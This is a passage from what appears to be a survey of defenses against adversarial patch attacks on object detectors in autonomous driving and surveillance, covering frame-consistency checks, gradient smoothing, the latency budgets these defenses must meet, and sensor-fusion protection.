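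Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, also compares frames. If the detector's output is inconsistent with its output for an earlier frame, the defense traces the pixels responsible and treats them as a patch. Mu reports good results on clean and attacked images from BDD100K, which contains real driving video. But tests on recorded video can't show whether a car would have braked in time. The method also has the same difficulty with a patch that works from the first frame.

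*Beyond Crash* placed Local Gradient Smoothing in front of a complete driving model and tested it on 14 routes, each with one intersection. The filter took about 10 ms per frame, compared with 832 ms in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. That fits the 50 ms budget for one camera, but processing 13 cameras in turn would take 130 ms. The filter also failed to remove the attack. It is meant to reduce high gradients, but the smoothed patch still had a gradient about ten times that of the surrounding background. *Beyond Crash* ruled out diffusion-based purification because it takes about 200 ms per frame.

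A car with several kinds of sensors has some protection that these tests don't measure. Waymo's lidar and radar detect a pedestrian by shape and distance, which a printed pattern on a shirt doesn't change. But lidar and radar can't read a speed limit or the color of a traffic light, so the car still has to rely on its cameras when there is a patch on a sign.

No published test appears to have run a patch defense inside a complete surveillance system, with several live streams, a tracker and an operator who receives the alarms. A tracker might make occasional checks more useful, because after one successful detection it could follow a person through frames where the patch hides them from the detector, though it could also lose them a frame later.
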